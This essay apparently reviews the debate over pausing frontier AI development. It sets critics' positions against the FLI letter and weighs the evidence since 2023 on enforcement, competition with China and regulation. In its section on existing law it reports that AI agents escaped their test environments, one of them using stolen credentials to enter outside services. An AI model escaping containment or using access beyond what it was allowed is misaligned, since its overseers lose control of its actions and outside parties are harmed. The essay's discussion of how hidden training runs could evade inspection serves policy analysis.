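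He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the large computing clusters, track every advanced graphics chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

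Yudkowsky also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. On 31 March he explained on Twitter that he meant the allies should be ready to bomb a data center even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He did not want the allies to use nuclear weapons first, and said the taboo against doing so still made sense to him.

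Thierer described Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal three times, less accurately each time. The joint R Street Institute essay of 6 April was close, describing airstrikes "even if doing so might precipitate the exchange of nuclear weapons", but it wrongly included developers among the targets. The next day, Thierer accused Yudkowsky in a blog post of being open to "the use of nuclear weapons" and called the idea "quite insane". In the June study, he wrote that, on this view, governments should consider airstrikes "potentially even with nuclear weapons". Yudkowsky had denied this reading before any of the three texts appeared.

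An accurate paraphrase would still have supported Thierer's main objection, since bombing a nuclear power's data center could start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky was open about this risk. He wrote that law and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that people who propose them should be honest about the consequences. He also agreed that a plan requiring every country to join voluntarily would fail, and he did not expect governments to adopt his own plan.

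Thierer and Yudkowsky agreed that a lasting worldwide ban would need close monitoring and the threat of force. Thierer concluded that the world should not attempt a ban, while Yudkowsky accepted these measures because he thought the alternative was extinction. They disagree mostly about how likely extinction is, which Thierer's arguments about enforcement cannot settle.

### Critics who expected a pause to backfire

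Some people who took catastrophic risk seriously thought a pause would increase it. In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted an online debate about an AI pause. According to *Pause For Thought*, a review of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the organizers found no one to defend the letter's simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought the labs would need more than six months to prepare their next large training runs anyway.

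Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the main case against pausing. She argued that alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, depends on testing ideas on real models and correcting mistakes. A pause would restrict researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. She wrote that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose systems to study and produced mostly theory, much of it misleading. In March, Cowen had similarly asked whether labs could stop progress and still improve safety testing.

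Her comparison with the years before 2020 is only partly fair. During a 2023 pause, researchers could still have studied GPT-4, and FLI believed even the developers of such models did not understand them. But some dangerous abilities may appear only in stronger models, and nobody could test safeguards against those during a pause.

Belrose also argued that progress would jump when the pause ended. Chip makers would keep improving their products during the pause, so labs would resume training with much better hardware. They would then build a far stronger system in one step instead of several modest ones, with less chance to find and fix problems along the way.

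The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Belrose estimated that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. At that rate, it would grow only about 15 percent in six months. Labs could also save money and stockpile chips during a pause, but the argument is still far stronger against a long pause than against the six-month one FLI requested.

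Belrose agreed with Thierer that advocates of a moratorium bear the burden of proof. She also thought that other countries would keep developing AI, and that a global authority strong enough to stop them could become a permanent tyranny. But her main aim was to prevent a catastrophe, while Thierer's was to protect innovation. Her essay therefore gives people who do not share his optimism a separate reason to oppose a pause.

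David Manheim, who supported a moratorium, replied that Belrose and others were attacking something different from what he proposed. He wanted an international agreement that would restrict dangerous systems but allow new ones that their developers had shown to be safe. A monitoring agency would approve small models quickly and examine the most advanced ones closely. Under this plan, safety researchers would continue to receive new models, and the restrictions would not all have to end on the same date.

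The reply answers much of the worry about a jump, but it requires regulators to recognize a dangerous model. It also makes prior approval permanent, which Thierer opposed from the start. Manheim responded to the worry about tyranny by pointing out that most treaties do some good and that none had led to a global dictatorship. *Pause For Thought* records that he came to think a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued. He also concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values.

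### Altman and Gates

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained in April 2023 that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". If so, an immediate six-month pause might have disrupted the leading lab little and achieved little.

Altman did not share Thierer's opposition to a powerful international regulator. Thierer quoted him as saying in March that the risks "probably do need a … global regulatory body". In May, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, Altman and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not ask for a pause, so signing it was not a reversal. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a later opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, describes a bigger shift, in which AI's leading supporters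 and critics now agree that companies should stop developing more advanced systems until they understand how the technology will develop.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also opposed the pause, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023). Gates doubted that asking "one particular group to pause" would solve the problem. His objection is close to Thierer's point about rivals, but it applies to a partial pause, not to one that every major lab joins.

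### The main positions compared

| Critic | Main objection to the letter | View of extreme risk | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer | Unworkable, costly, and risky while rivals continue | Often inflated | Existing law, soft law, international dialogue |
| Ng and LeCun | Delays useful technology for little gain | Implausible for decades | Regulate products, not research |
| Bloomberg Opinion | Would grow into opposition to progress | Worth monitoring | Risk research, best practices, transparency |
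| Bailey | Demands impossible foresight | Doubtful, given past predictions | Gradual release, trial and error |
| Cowen | Politicians could extend it indefinitely | Not central to his case | Keep developing, stay ahead of rivals |
| Villasenor | Legally doubtful and hard to enforce | Acknowledges new risks generally | No government moratorium |
| Gebru, Bender and co-authors | Hype hides corporate abuses | A distraction | Rules on transparency, accountability and labor |
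| Narayanan and Kapoor | Ignores present harms; containment will fail | A valid long-term concern | Product safety and consumer protection |
| Yudkowsky | Far too weak | Extinction is the likely result | Indefinite worldwide ban, enforced if necessary |
| Belrose | Slows safety work; progress jumps afterwards | Real, mainly from sudden jumps | Continue development and alignment research |
| Altman (2023) | Lacks technical detail | A global priority | Probably a global regulator |

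## The disputed points and the evidence since 2023

The labs did not pause in 2023, no government forced them to, and they went on to train more powerful models. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI ability, on which the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 at about 8 points. Individual companies have paused briefly. Kahn (2026) noted in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

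Nobody tried a pause. This fits Thierer's prediction that rivals would not agree to stop, but it does not show that a pause would have failed. The evidence on the main disputes is therefore indirect.

### Could anyone enforce a pause?

Thierer argued that officials cannot police code and computing power as they police uranium, and that they struggle even with uranium. In early 2023 international inspectors reported that about 2.5 tons of it had gone missing from a site in Libya. Thierer doubted that algorithms would be any easier to control, although the inspectors did detect the missing uranium.

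The best reply is that inspectors could count chips instead of examining code. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined how governments checked compliance with three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on tests. The strongest inspection system for each kind had no known major failures, but weaker earlier systems did fail. Inspectors once concentrated on the sites that governments had declared, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite the inspections. Governments then gave inspectors more power to look for secret sites.

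Baker concluded that checking large training runs could be about as hard as tasks nuclear inspectors had already managed, but only after substantial preparation. Engineers would need secure ways to check chips without exposing company secrets, and governments would need a limited inspection system they could expand later. Thierer cited the paper in a footnote about killer robots but did not discuss this conclusion there. The conclusion partly supports him, since a pause that began in March 2023 would have started with neither in place.

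In *How to Catch a GPU*, a review for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with AI catastrophe, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals. They think governments could track new chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors could also monitor chips at known data centers and, as a last resort, cut the power.

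Hidden data centers are a bigger problem. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a government trying to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips or even 100,000. Training GPT-4 reportedly took about 25,000 older, slower chips, so a secret run of that size might have escaped detection.

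A developer could also cheat at sites that inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a developer might split one training run among several small data centers or disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model. Limiting the speed of connections between chips might block large training runs while allowing ordinary use, but they saw many drawbacks to this approach.

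These proposals are also relevant to Thierer's complaint that nobody had defined what to pause. Four of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, but their limits differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Any limit would also have to fall as training methods improve, and the lower it falls, the stronger Thierer's contrast with uranium becomes.

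Even good technology would not make rivals trust each other. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that neither the United States nor China would slow down without proof that the other had. It cites the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which was making advanced phone chips within a year of the United States restricting chip exports. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how each government would check whether the other was complying.

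The nuclear record supports both sides. The Washington Free Beacon points out that four countries have acquired the bomb since the nonproliferation treaty took effect, joining the five recognized nuclear powers of that time. Inspections can expose a treaty member that cheats, but they cannot make a country join. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea withdrew before its first test.

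The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a precedent. In its account, scientists halted potentially hazardous experiments before agreeing on rules at the conference, and the field then advanced quickly. This is close to what FLI wanted from the labs, and it shows that a temporary halt can end in rules instead of a permanent ban. But the biologists were mostly academics who chose to stop, and they were not competing for a huge commercial market or a military advantage. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a voluntary pause but offers little guidance on how to stop an unwilling company or country.

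A trial of inspections would settle more than further argument would. The United States and China could open a few data centers to each other's inspectors, then hide a test cluster and see whether the inspectors find it.

### Would a pause have helped China?

If the United States leads by L months and pauses alone for P months while China keeps its pace, the American lead shrinks to L − P. For a six-month pause:

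| American lead before the pause | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| 14 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | None |
| 4 months | China leads by 2 months |

FLI replied in 2023 that six months was too short for others to catch up. That is correct only if the lead was longer than six months. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This comparison assumes that Chinese labs would progress as fast without new American models to learn from, so it may overstate how much of the lead American labs would lose.

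The lead was probably near the top of that range when FLI wrote. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best American models outscored the best Chinese ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. By March 2026 the gap was 2.7 percent. Percentage points do not convert neatly into months, but the 2023 gap was wide enough to make FLI's reply plausible for that year.

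The proposed six-month pause would be much less plausible now. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so a six-month American pause could put China ahead.

Thierer's own view of the American lead over China changed just as sharply. In June 2024 he testified that American developers were "firmly in the driver's seat". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled leading American systems at a lower reported cost. That April, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that China had caught up and that he was "as stunned as all of you". If his 2024 assessment was right, a short pause in 2023 would have put the American lead at less risk than his warnings suggested.

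Thierer concluded from DeepSeek that export controls would not contain China and that America had to "race ahead". But China had closed most of the gap while American labs were already racing. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a country gains little by giving up safety rules to extend its lead, because leads disappear within months. A pause could easily erase such a short lead, but losing it would also matter less.

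Some writers doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI plan focuses on spreading AI through industry and never mentions superintelligence. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious national effort would require. This weakens the claim that Beijing would use a pause to rush toward superintelligence, although several Chinese companies say they want to build AI with general human-level abilities.

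Pause supporters also object that they want an international pause, not one by America alone. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause". He quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that China signs, and Yudkowsky, who wants enough major powers to stop together. Alexander accepts that China might refuse or cheat, but thinks it has a strong incentive to agree because it is behind.

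His reply suits these later proposals better than it does the 2023 letter. FLI wanted every key actor to join, but its letter addressed the labs, included no plan for negotiating with Beijing, and called for the pause to begin immediately. A joint pause would preserve the American lead, so the case for one depends largely on whether China would accept it. A serious offer from Washington would be the best way to find out.

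### Are existing law and soft law enough?

In his June 2023 study, Thierer accepted some precautionary regulation of killer robots on the grounds that everyone would agree the risks were "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic". In 2023, people could dismiss the idea of an AI system escaping its developers' control as speculation. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had reached real computer systems outside the test.

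OpenAI's incident was the most serious. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), an AI agent left its test environment unnoticed and used stolen credentials to enter several outside services. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agent over two and a half days. People have also used AI in deliberate attacks. The Washington Free Beacon reports that Chinese hackers used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites.

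These harms are tangible, and they may be partly irreversible, since nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. They have not been catastrophic, so they do not fully meet Thierer's test. FLI's case is stronger than it was in 2023, but it still depends on a prediction that more capable models will cause much worse accidents.

The OpenAI incident also exposes a gap in the laws Thierer relied on. The model was for internal use only, so there was no product for a safety agency to recall and no customer for the company to deceive. Victims might still sue, but only after the damage was done. This supports FLI's decision to focus on what happens before release.

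Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, drew the opposite lesson in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (2026). He blamed the Anthropic and Meta incidents on the people who set up the tests. They had accidentally given the models internet access, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Londoño conceded that the OpenAI incident was "a stronger loss-of-control case", but thought the remedy was better test environments. He argued that a pause would let attackers catch up with defenders, who need the most advanced models to find weaknesses first.

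Test design explains much of what happened, but the incident still partly supports FLI's complaint that labs could not reliably control their models, because a lab accidentally connected one to the internet. The evidence on the argument about defenders is also mixed. According to The AI Daily Brief, Hugging Face defended itself with the help of an open Chinese model, so in this case the defender did not need the most advanced system.

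Soft law had some effect after the fact, since OpenAI chose to pause training and tighten its security. But officials have moved beyond voluntary measures. The Australian Institute of International Affairs reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. If so, the government already had more power over AI companies than Villasenor thought. President Trump, who had favored a hands-off policy, ordered officials that month to prepare a framework for safety testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the order should go further and make testing mandatory.

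The next few years should show who is right. Londoño's diagnosis will look sound if labs improve their test environments and the escapes stop, but voluntary measures will be much harder to defend if stronger models keep escaping from better tests.

### The renewed calls and the replies

FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, went beyond a pause and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable.

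The next appeals came from the industry. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would be good to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" development of the most advanced systems. The project disputes that self-improving software will become all-powerful. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion.

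In July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view in the industry that a slowdown may be needed but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. FLI made a similar point about competition in 2023.

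Some critics replied that the employees could stop working on the technology. According to The AI Daily Brief, Thierer called it outrageous for America's two leading labs to seek worldwide limits on the whole sector. He argued that a global body would not restrain China and would leave the country more vulnerable.

In August, before announcing his bill to ban superintelligence, Senator Sanders wrote to the heads of leading AI companies to demand a pause. He cited the escapes from testing, as well as new viruses that Stanford researchers had made with AI's help. Londoño answered that these viruses kill drug-resistant bacteria and could lead to treatments, which a pause would delay. Like the medical argument of 2023, this reply needs evidence that the research depends on ever larger general-purpose models.

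In September Amodei urged AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Digital Journal's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, while Altman had criticized it. Skeptics suspect that the companies want rules that hold back smaller competitors. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has called Amodei's plans regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself.

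By December Amodei had made a more specific proposal. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he wants labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. If the wait stopped all progress in America alone, it would use up two or three months of a four-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

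Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a full pause only as a verifiable global freeze that includes China. In International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Amodei calls the chances of that "very low" but says "we should try". Thierer has long agreed that the chances are low, but unlike Amodei, he thinks the attempt itself is dangerous because a body able to enforce such a freeze would have too much power.
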